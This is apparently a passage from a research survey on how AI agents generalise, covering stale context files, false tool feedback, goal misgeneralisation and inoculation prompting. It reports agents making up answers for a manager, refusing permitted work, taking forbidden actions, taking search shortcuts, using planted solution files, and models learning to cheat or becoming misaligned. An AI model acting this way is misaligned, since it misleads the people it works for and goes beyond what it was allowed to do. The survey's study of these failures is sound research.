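Training on more varied harnesses clearly helped with new combinations. With Claude Code, however, training on 18 harnesses was only 1.1 points better than training on one well-chosen harness in which all five components were non-standard. Much of the improvement with Claude Code may come from training with any unfamiliar names and distracting details, which stops the agent from relying on the usual ones.

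Training with more harnesses did not always improve performance. On one benchmark, training with a balanced set of 18 harnesses led to a score of 52.8 on unseen combinations of components. A random set of 18 led to 47.9, slightly less than a set of just three that included every version of every component. Training with all 243 harnesses was also worse than training with the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. But the total amount of training was fixed, so by our calculation each harness had about 267 training tasks in a set of 18 and only about 20 in the full set. The full set might have done better with more training.

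### Simulated environments

A language model can simulate an environment, which avoids the need to build and run real software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* used its world model to simulate about 4,000 environments for an agent that handles everyday digital work, such as scheduling and sorting email. Training in these environments raised the agent's score on one real benchmark from 65.4 to 69.7 and on another from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the benefit depended on how well the simulator predicted real responses.

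The simulator also needed information about the environment. In tests with software tools, training with a basic simulation lowered the score on one real benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5 and raised the score on another from 21.5 to 24.6. The researchers then gave the simulator a summary of the hidden state, such as the contents of a database, with instructions about when to produce errors or incomplete results. The scores rose to 36.1 and 33.8. The summary went to the simulator, not the agent, and made the agent's practice more realistic and more demanding.

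### Why invented facts rule out recall

Suppose an agent is learning to answer questions with a search engine, and one question asks for the capital of France. A language model can take a shortcut by answering from memory, which earns full reward without searching. In a world where every person and place is invented, it can't answer from memory and has to search.

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to generate a world of fictional people, short articles about them, and questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" A program calculates the exact answers. After training on about 55,000 questions, the agents did as well in a newly generated world of the same size, and slightly worse in one ten times larger.

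Training in the invented world also made the models better at answering questions about the real world. Qwen2.5-3B's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, rose from 40.1 to 60.9. Training on real questions gave a higher average score (56.7 against 52.2) on three benchmarks based on the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia as the training questions. On three newer benchmarks, this model did better after training in the invented world.

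Two of the newer benchmarks ask the same questions, one with real names and the other with invented names, so the difference in scores directly shows the effect of recall. The untrained model scored 8 points higher with real names. Training on real questions widened the gap to 11 points, while training in the invented world reduced it to about zero.

Agents can still find shortcuts when the facts are invented. Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, such as a friend whose hobby is reading. The agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare hobby often led straight to the right article. They then stopped breaking questions into steps and performed worse on real questions. Adding comparisons, such as who is older, mainly helped with real comparison questions.

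*Qwen-AgentWorld* took a similar approach, with 1,000 fictional worlds and a simulated search engine whose result lists gave only partial answers. Training with this engine raised one agent's score on a real search benchmark from 34.0 to 50.3, while training with a live search engine for the same number of steps reached 45.6. The agent trained with the simulated engine learned to open more pages per task, from 2.5 to 4.0, while the one trained with the live engine learned to open fewer. Using fictional worlds also avoids teaching the agent false facts that a simulator might invent about real people or companies.

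### How new are the test environments?

Many of the test environments in these studies, like XLand's, differ from the training environments only in detail. Yao and colleagues' held-out tasks come from the same collection as the training tasks and use the same command line, even when the subject area is new. Bai and colleagues' 18 test harnesses are new combinations of components that all occurred in training. Kabra and colleagues generated new worlds with entirely new facts, but the articles and questions follow the same templates.

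The 30 puzzles that Zhu and colleagues set aside are a stronger test because they have their own rules. However, they were drawn at random from a pool that includes several similar games about crossing a grid, so the training set probably contained puzzles very similar to some of the test puzzles. Shen and colleagues' unseen families range from very similar to the training problems to quite different.

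Benchmarks from outside a study usually have different tools, tasks and scoring from its training environments. Shen and colleagues' agent improved by only 2.8 points out of 100 on a benchmark of general tool use. In a simulated online business that runs for 365 days, its average final balance was 3.4 times the untrained model's. But largely the same team designed that benchmark, and running the business involves dividing limited resources over time, as many of the training problems did.

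An outside benchmark is not used in the agent training, but the underlying language model may have been trained earlier on text about similar tasks, or on the benchmark itself. In a newly generated fictional world, the facts are new to the model, but it may already have learned the skills, since its earlier training text certainly discussed friends, parents and sisters.

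## What happens when a summary is wrong, incomplete or ignored?

Almost all the summaries discussed so far were true. In deployment, a manual can be out of date, a tool description can leave out a danger, and the person who writes the prompt can be mistaken. An agent can make two opposite errors. It can trust false information over what the environment shows, like a robot that keeps trying door A because its summary names it. Or it can fail to use true information, like a robot that tries door A from habit when its summary names door B. Reducing one error can increase the other. For example, a robot that always obeys its summary never ignores true information, but it also follows false information, and never reading the summary has the reverse effect.

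### False feedback

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested what happens when an agent's tools return false information. Their agents answered questions from HotpotQA and judged claims from FEVER, a set of statements to check against Wikipedia. Each agent had at most eight steps, in which it could search, look things up in a page, or finish with an answer. Only the search results varied, not the prompt or the available actions. The results were faithful, shuffled so that paragraphs came from the wrong pages, or empty so that the agent had to rely on its own knowledge. In a smaller test, a calculator's answers were wrong by about 10%.

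| Task | Model | Faithful | None | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Arithmetic problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one, and the others are percentages correct. In every row, corrupted feedback was worse than none. GPT-4o's scores had the furthest to fall because it could already answer many of the questions without feedback. Suppose a search tool either works or fails for the whole of each question. We calculate from the table that Qwen2.5-7B should use the tool if the tool fails on fewer than 56% of HotpotQA questions, but GPT-4o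 should use it only if it fails on fewer than 21%.

These scores do not show that the agents based their answers on what they read. FEVER has only a few possible verdicts, so blind guessing would score far above 3% or 11%. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps when its HotpotQA results were shuffled, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out of steps. An agent that gets no results has a clearer reason to stop and answer from memory.

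A better test of misplaced trust used wrong pages on the right topic. When searches kept returning these pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below its 22.3 without evidence. When only the first search returned a wrong page and later searches worked, it scored 39.1, close to its score with faithful results. In a separate test, however, corrupting just the first result caused a large share of the damage for Qwen2.5-7B, which is hard to reconcile with this recovery. A single false result did much less harm to GPT-4o's performance.

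The researchers also tried two simple repairs, with 30% to 70% of results corrupted. Warning the models that tools might be unreliable raised HotpotQA scores by 1 to 6 points. The other repair ran each search twice and returned nothing unless the two results agreed. With 70% of results corrupted, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. Llama could answer few of the questions without searching, so it did worse when searches returned nothing.

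When only 30% of results were true, the double search also discarded most of the true ones, because two independent results are both true only 9% of the time. In the tests with Qwen2.5-7B, it accepted 8% of results at this corruption rate, none of them false.

This study corrupted the agent's observations but left its prompt accurate. When the summary is false, the observations can still be accurate, so the agent can gather evidence against the summary, as it could when only the first search failed. But a summary usually stays in the prompt for the whole episode, and a language model may give more weight to its prompt than to a search result. The study therefore shows that false information can be worse than none, but not how often a false summary would be worse than no summary.

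### Mistaken explanations and missing information

A bug report often includes the user's guess about the cause, which is in effect a small summary of how the program works. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a report about a function that should average scores over the selected categories. The function ignored the selection and averaged over all categories, but the user thought this happened only when the selection included category 0. The agent accepted this guess and wrote a special case for category 0, which left the real fault in place.

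To test this more widely, the researchers chose bug reports that at least three of five models had solved. A language model added a plausible but false diagnosis to each report. An agent then worked on each bug until it had gathered the relevant evidence, and each tested model chose the next step. Another language model judged whether that step followed the false diagnosis.

The 11 models that completed the whole benchmark accepted the false diagnosis in 20% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 49% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score, we calculate that it clearly resisted in about 41% of cases and responded uncertainly in the other 38%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The test also covered only one step, and an agent that went on to run its code might have discovered the mistake.

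*MIRAGE-Bench* also shows what agents do when they lack information. In a simulated company, an agent had to ask a manager to approve taking some code offline. The manager asked how long it would be unavailable. The agent answered one to two weeks, although nothing in its instructions or observations supported this. In tests with similar questions, the same 11 models made up an answer or overlooked the question in 32% to 50% of cases. They should have admitted that they did not know or asked the person who had set the task.

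### Outdated instructions

Programmers who use coding agents often add a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to a repository (the folder that holds a project's code). The file may describe how the code is organised, how to test it and which conventions to follow. The agent's harness normally puts the file in the prompt, so it serves as an environment summary.

Code changes, and people forget to update these files. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), Treude and Baltes checked 356 repositories and found that 23% contained references to code that no longer existed. Developers of coding agents make the same mistake. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that for 24 days, a file in OpenAI's Codex repository contained an instruction for agents to update a deleted document.

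An agent soon notices a missing document, but other outdated instructions are harder to detect. In one case from the same paper, an old rule required agents to store amounts of money as floating-point numbers, which cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. The existing code avoided rounding errors by counting whole cents, but the agents followed the rule even with that code in front of them. *Codified Context* (2026), a report on building a large program with agents, describes at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

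In the money example, the agents may not have believed anything false. "Store money as floating-point numbers" could describe the existing code, or it could be an order to change how new code is written. The harness for Claude Code adds a sentence telling the model to adhere to the file, which favours the second reading. *Stale Instruction Files* proposes adding a sentence that tells the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation disagrees with it. This makes the priority clear, but it would be the wrong advice for a team that had just adopted a new convention and not yet changed its old code.

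### Planted solutions

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, studied the opposite error by leaving complete solutions where agents would find them. They used three benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench has tasks at a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Verified has real bugs to fix.
- AppWorld has everyday tasks, such as managing email and calendars, in simulated apps.

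In the first two, the researchers put the solution in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help text, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". An agent counted as having found the solution if the file name or the note appeared on its screen. It counted as having used the solution if any of its commands referred to it, which is a generous definition. The table gives the percentage of all runs in which each model found and used the solution.

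| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b: found / used | GLM-4.7: found / used | Command A: found / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2 / 37.1 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 79.7 / 50.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2 / 17.4 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 93.9 / 14.8 |
| AppWorld | 97.5 / 0.5 | 100.0 / 0.3 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

The planted solutions therefore helped less than one might expect, raising gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but by only 2.6 points on AppWorld and 1 point on SWE-Bench.

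Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are relevant but unexpected. Some agents may instead have noticed the solution but held back because using it looked like cheating. A person who found an answer key during an exam might ignore it for the same reason, which would not show a lack of curiosity.

Several results favour the first explanation. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution just as often when the file was called "README.md", a name that gives no reason to suspect cheating. On SWE-Bench, agents were less likely to use the solution when they had a special tool for editing files, although the tool has no bearing on whether using the solution is honest. When gpt-oss-120b found a solution on Terminal-Bench, it used it 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the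 highest.

The researchers also had a language model read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote after finding a solution that they did not use. In over 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the model never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned it in 50% of these runs, and GLM-4.7 in 76%. Neither model ever described the solution as a possible trap, and they stated a preference for solving the task independently in between 0.2% and 4.9% of runs.

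However, the judge had no category for runs in which the agent thought using the solution would be cheating. It might have counted such runs as a preference for independent work, or grouped them with runs that mentioned the solution without planning to use it. That second group made up 45% of gpt-oss-120b's unused solutions on Terminal-Bench. An agent may also have reasons that it does not write down.

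The evidence for holding back is strongest in AppWorld. An agent can open a file just to see what it contains, but the solution command had only one purpose, which its description made clear. More reasoning hardly increased its use. Even in AppWorld, though, among the runs that left the command unused, 78% of gpt-oss-120b's and almost all of GLM-4.7's never mentioned it. In one example, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among the available apps and went straight on to the phone app.

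Prompting also made the agent use the file more often. On Terminal-Bench, use rose from 37% to 53% when a message, sent as the agent found the file, asked it to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant. Use rose to 95% when the prompt told the agent to find and run the file. Both explanations predict this, because the instruction directs the agent's attention to the file and also gives it permission to use it. A better test would tell the agent in advance that it may use anything it finds, without mentioning the file.

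Inattention probably explains most of the unused solutions, but these experiments cannot show how many agents deliberately chose not to use them. The distinction matters to designers because an agent that overlooks a solution may also overlook a warning about thin ice, while one that rejects a solution because it seems like cheating may still read warnings carefully.

Training affects how often agents use what they find. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Command A on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. When AppWorld runs included a planted solution, the first copy succeeded more often than the second (44.2% compared with 34.5%) but used the solution less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). This fits the earlier argument that training rewards an agent only for reading what helps it during training. The researchers tried three ways of training agents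 to use unexpected information, and none worked.

Agents also break task rules that are in their prompts. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) examined 142 failed attempts at work such as changing airline bookings. Some agents took forbidden actions, and others refused permitted ones. Among other remedies, Song and colleagues propose having the software check the rules, so that success depends less on the agent's reading of them. This and other changes to the environment raised average success rates by 6.7 to 12.5%.

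### Do context files help coding agents?

An agent can follow a true summary without getting better results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written context files. The agents worked with no context file, one generated by a language model, or the developers' own. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task.

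| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% ($1.15) | 65.2% ($1.33) | 70.3% ($1.30) |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% ($0.38) | 68.1% ($0.57) | 68.1% ($0.54) |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% ($0.18) | 50.7% ($0.20) | 55.8% ($0.19) |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% ($0.13) | 47.1% ($0.15) | 53.6% ($0.15) |

Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, and the model-written files lowered it by about 2. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. Both kinds raised costs by roughly a fifth.

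The agents did act on the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But the files' descriptions of how the code was organised did not help them find the relevant code files sooner.

The agents could likely learn the same things from the repository itself. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed all other documentation, the model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. Similarly, telling the robot at the two doors where the exit was didn't help when it could already identify the right door.

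Another reason is that many failures come from a lack of skill. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, with three attempts at each. Putting the context file in the prompt changed Claude Code's success rate from 53.3% to 55.6% and Codex's from 58.8% to 56.9%. In attempts that nearly succeeded, the agents had usually made a design or programming mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, because it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

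One repository's context file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and this did seem to help. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. This comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment. But it makes sense that the most useful information in a summary is what the agent could otherwise learn only by making a wasteful mistake.

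Context files may also save time more generally. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 124 small tasks from ten repositories. With the context file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median amount of text Codex generated fell by 17%. Gloaguen and colleagues, by contrast, found that context files raised costs. Lulla and colleagues limited the tasks to changes of at most 100 lines and chose repositories whose files covered conventions, structure and the project's purpose, so the files may have suited the tasks better. They did not measure whether the code was correct, so some of the saving could have come from less careful work.

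### Weighing a summary against evidence

An agent should neither obey its summary regardless of what happens nor abandon it at the first sign of trouble. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two sources of information. Suppose a robot's summary names door A as the exit, and such summaries are right 90% of the time. The right door sticks on 20% of tries, while the wrong door never opens. The robot tries door A, and it doesn't open. The probability that A is the exit is now

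P(A | failed try) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.28 ≈ 0.64.

The robot should therefore try door A again. If that fails too, the same calculation puts the probability of A at 0.036/0.136, or about 0.26, and the robot should switch to door B. A robot that trusted its summary completely would never switch. One that ignored it would switch too early, because it would start with a probability of 0.5 for each door and lower the probability of A to 0.17 after one failure.

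The second update assumes that the door sticks independently on each try. If a door that sticks once stays stuck, the second failure adds no information, and the probability remains 0.64. Similarly, eight false results from a broken search tool have a common cause and are not eight independent pieces of evidence, so an agent should look for a different source rather than repeat the search.

The agent also needs a realistic estimate of how reliable its summary is. One outdated reference is enough for a repository to count among the 23% that have them, so that figure doesn't measure what share of the statements in context files are false. A warning can be worth acting on even when it is probably wrong. If falling through ice would destroy a robot and the detour is short, the robot should go round even if there is only a 10% chance that the ice is thin.

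## When does a capable agent pursue the wrong goal in a new environment?

An agent can have true information, use it skilfully and still do the wrong thing, because training taught it a different goal from the one its designers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It becomes possible when pursuing a stand-in for the goal earns as much reward in training as pursuing the goal itself. For example, if the goal was always in the same place during training, the agent may learn to go to that place instead of seeking the goal.

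### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, one of the Procgen video games. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

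An agent that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck, and Langosco and colleagues counted these failures separately from levels in which the agent reached the end without the coin. They argue that reaching the end without the coin may be the more dangerous failure, because an incompetent agent does harm only by accident, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

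They also propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by an arbitrary rule. In a small gridworld, a path that led straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that became random when the starting point moved. Goal misgeneralisation is goal-directed behaviour that earns low reward. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the agent.

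The reward function was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points. But "get the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn. Two parts of the agent's network had even learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The actor, which chooses the actions, had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials.

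Agents in other games also learned stand-ins for the intended goal. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

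Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much less likely to miss it. But the researchers knew what the agent was mistaking for the goal and how to vary the levels to correct the mistake. In a more complicated environment, designers may not know either of these things.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose that the training program should look for these levels itself. It can do this by measuring regret, which is how much return a policy π loses in a level θ compared with the best policy for that level:

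G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′.

Suppose a coin gives a reward of 1. It is at the end of 99% of training levels and off the agent's usual path in the rest. A policy that always runs to the end earns 0.99 on average, and one that goes to the coin earns 1, so correcting the goal raises the average reward in ordinary training by only 0.01. But the first policy's regret is 0 when the coin is at the end and 1 when it has moved. If the training program selects the levels with the highest regret, this policy trains only on levels where the coin has moved, and it earns nothing until it learns to look for the coin.

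Selecting levels with low returns would not work as well as selecting levels with high regret. If a wall seals off the coin, every policy earns 0, so the agent has nothing to learn there. The regret is also 0, so a program that selects for high regret leaves the level out.

This kind of training ideally produces a minimax regret policy, which makes the highest regret in any level as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems that compare this aim with maximising average return. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the policy can see the whole level.

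The first theorem divides levels into two types. In ordinary levels, any policy that is best for the stand-in is also best for the true goal. In distinguishing levels, some policy that is best for the stand-in loses more than C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The theorem assumes that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the stand-in perfectly and loses more than βC in deployment. Such a policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α. In the coin example, running to the end is good enough if ε = 0.01, but it earns nothing if every coin in deployment has moved.

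The second theorem concerns a policy whose highest regret in any level is within ε of the lowest that any policy could achieve. Since the policy sees the whole level, it could in principle act perfectly in every level, so that lowest value is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in each level, and at most ε on average over any mixture of levels. If the policy can't see part of the level, as with the two doors, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

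The first theorem shows that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal, not that it will. The second theorem covers only levels the training program can select. It also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels, which designers are least likely to have checked.

### Regret in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and in distinguishing levels the cheese and the dish were in different places. The third was a version of the keys and chests game. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

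Domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, needed about 10% distinguishing levels to teach the right goal in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. Two other methods, PLR and ACCEL, favour levels with high regret. PLR stores these levels and replays them, and ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner maze, both methods taught the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels.

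These methods have to estimate regret, and the estimate can be wrong. The most successful combination paired ACCEL with a program that solved each maze to find the best possible return. It was robust in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But few real problems have such a program, so the researchers also tested a more realistic estimate, which compares the agent's average return in a level with the highest return it has ever obtained there.

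With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the chest maze. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent that concentrates on keys rarely opens many chests by chance. For example, if the agent has only ever opened one of three chests in a level, its best result equals its average, and the estimated regret is zero. The training program then drops a level it should have kept.

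The methods also had trouble when they could not obtain distinguishing levels. PLR can replay only levels that it has already drawn, and in the main experiments ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When its changes could do this, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation even if the original training levels included no distinguishing ones. The designer therefore still has to include a change that can create distinguishing levels, such as moving the cheese, but does not have to identify it as important.

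### Which goal will the agent learn?

It would help designers if they could predict an agent's goal from its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small mazes, each containing a goal object with a colour and a shape. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent to reach a second object, which gave another 96 agents. They tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, some with new colours or shapes. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects.

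Nothing in training determined what an agent should do with two unfamiliar objects. It could have wandered about, or had circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. To check for this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system for rating chess players. If the scores of A and B are V_A and V_B, the agent should reach A first with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

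A lead of 200 points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 76%.

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs identified the preferred object in the remaining pairs 89.7% of the time, so the agents' preferences were mostly consistent. This figure excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

Shape usually affected preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. But there is no general rule that agents prefer shape. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. Langosco and colleagues had also found a preference for colour in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

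Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had brought it any reward in the second stage.

### How the prediction method works

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, w. An object's value is

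V(φ) = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's features and S is a matrix that represents how strongly training on one feature affects the value of each feature. The predicted probability that the agent reaches object A before B is

e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B) + 1),

where the 1 stands for the possibility that it reaches neither.

The method predicts what an agent will prefer by simulating each stage of its training, starting with the same w for every agent. It adjusts w to make reaching the goal more likely, until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. Brown and Young chose S and the method's two other settings by fitting them to the trained agents' behaviour.

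A simplified version shows why early goals persist. Suppose all values start at 0, the target is 1, and training on one feature does not affect the others. Each stage then raises the goal's value to 1, and its colour and shape share the increase in proportion to their strengths. With the fitted strengths of 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses, we calculate these final values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
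|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent already values red at 0.56, so the value of a red cross is only 0.44 short of the target. The second stage of training divides this 0.44 between red and the cross shape, so crosses end up with a value of 0.29 instead of 0.66. The diamond keeps its value of 0.44 because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Brown and Young saw both effects in their agents. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound later paired with the light.

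The full method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of cases that were not near-ties, or 79.0% when the researchers disregarded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7%, so earlier goals matter. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full method, with 87.1% and 78.6%. The order of training therefore explains little of the variation overall, though it makes a large difference for some pairs of goals.

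Brown and Young used one kind of network in one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Their method also needs a list of the features that the agent might come to value. In a maze, these are a few colours and shapes, but nobody has such a list for an agent that handles someone's email.

### Does it help to name the goal?

Stating the goal in the summary probably would not be enough to avoid the problem, although none of the experiments above tested this. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem, the policy observes the whole level, including the cheese, and can still learn to go to the corner.

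If every CoinRun level came with the instruction "get the coin" and the coin was always at the end, the agent could ignore the instruction, just as the robot could when its exit was always door A.

Varying the instruction helps, but the agent can still learn the wrong meaning. Suppose each level contains a coin and a gem, and the instruction names one of them. If the coin is always on the right and the gem on the left, the agent has to read the instruction to do well. But it may learn that "coin" means "go right", and then take the gem when the objects swap places. Naming the goal solves the problem only if training includes enough levels where the named object is not in its usual place. If the objects swap places in 1% of levels, an agent that learned the wrong meaning still earns an average reward of 0.99, the same as the agent that always ran to the end.

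A language model has an advantage here because it has learned what a coin is before this training starts. If the coin is always at the end, training doesn't penalise the model for using the right meaning, but it doesn't favour that meaning over a shortcut either, and the shortcut may be easier to strengthen. The tool-using model that Tajdini and colleagues trained had access to descriptions of its tools, yet it learned to choose tools by their familiar names.

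### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Sometimes designers know that their training data or rewards encourage the wrong behaviour but cannot easily correct them. They can instead change the training instructions to ask for the unwanted behaviour, then return to ordinary instructions after training. This is called inoculation prompting, and two teams published papers on it in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered other questions in the same way. But when every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that instruction, though it still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish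 but no longer used capitals.

The same method works on more serious problems. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. The model still wrote insecure code, but it almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code didn't help, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

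In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe a test that resembles CoinRun. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 2 or less. Mentioning ambiance therefore went with a high rating in training, just as the end of the level went with the coin in CoinRun. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower ratings.

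Ordinary training made the model much less accurate on the test data. When the training instructions stated that reviews in the ambiance category had higher ratings, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that wrongly named food or shoe size as the clue worked much worse. Unlike moving the coin in 2% of levels, this method needed no training examples in which the stand-in failed, but the researchers had to know what the stand-in was.

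### Why it might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training pushes the model less towards a general change. For a single yes-or-no choice, the push from each training example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the choice in the example. If a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without an instruction and 99% of the time with one, the push towards Spanish is proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.01 with it.

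They tested this idea by teaching a small model that a character, Bob, speaks Spanish. Telling the model "You are Bob" then worked about as well as explicitly instructing it to speak Spanish. They had also taught the model that Alice writes in capitals, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and they couldn't explain why.

If this explanation is right, the instructions that most strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning should also be the best at preventing the model from learning it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four cases. In a fifth case, none of their instructions made the model cheat on coding problems before fine-tuning, yet several still prevented it from learning to cheat. That model had not been trained to follow instructions, and may have learned to do so during fine-tuning.

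Wording can also matter more than the explanation suggests. In a test where a model learned to agree with users about maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Inoculation may also wear off with longer training. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

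### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

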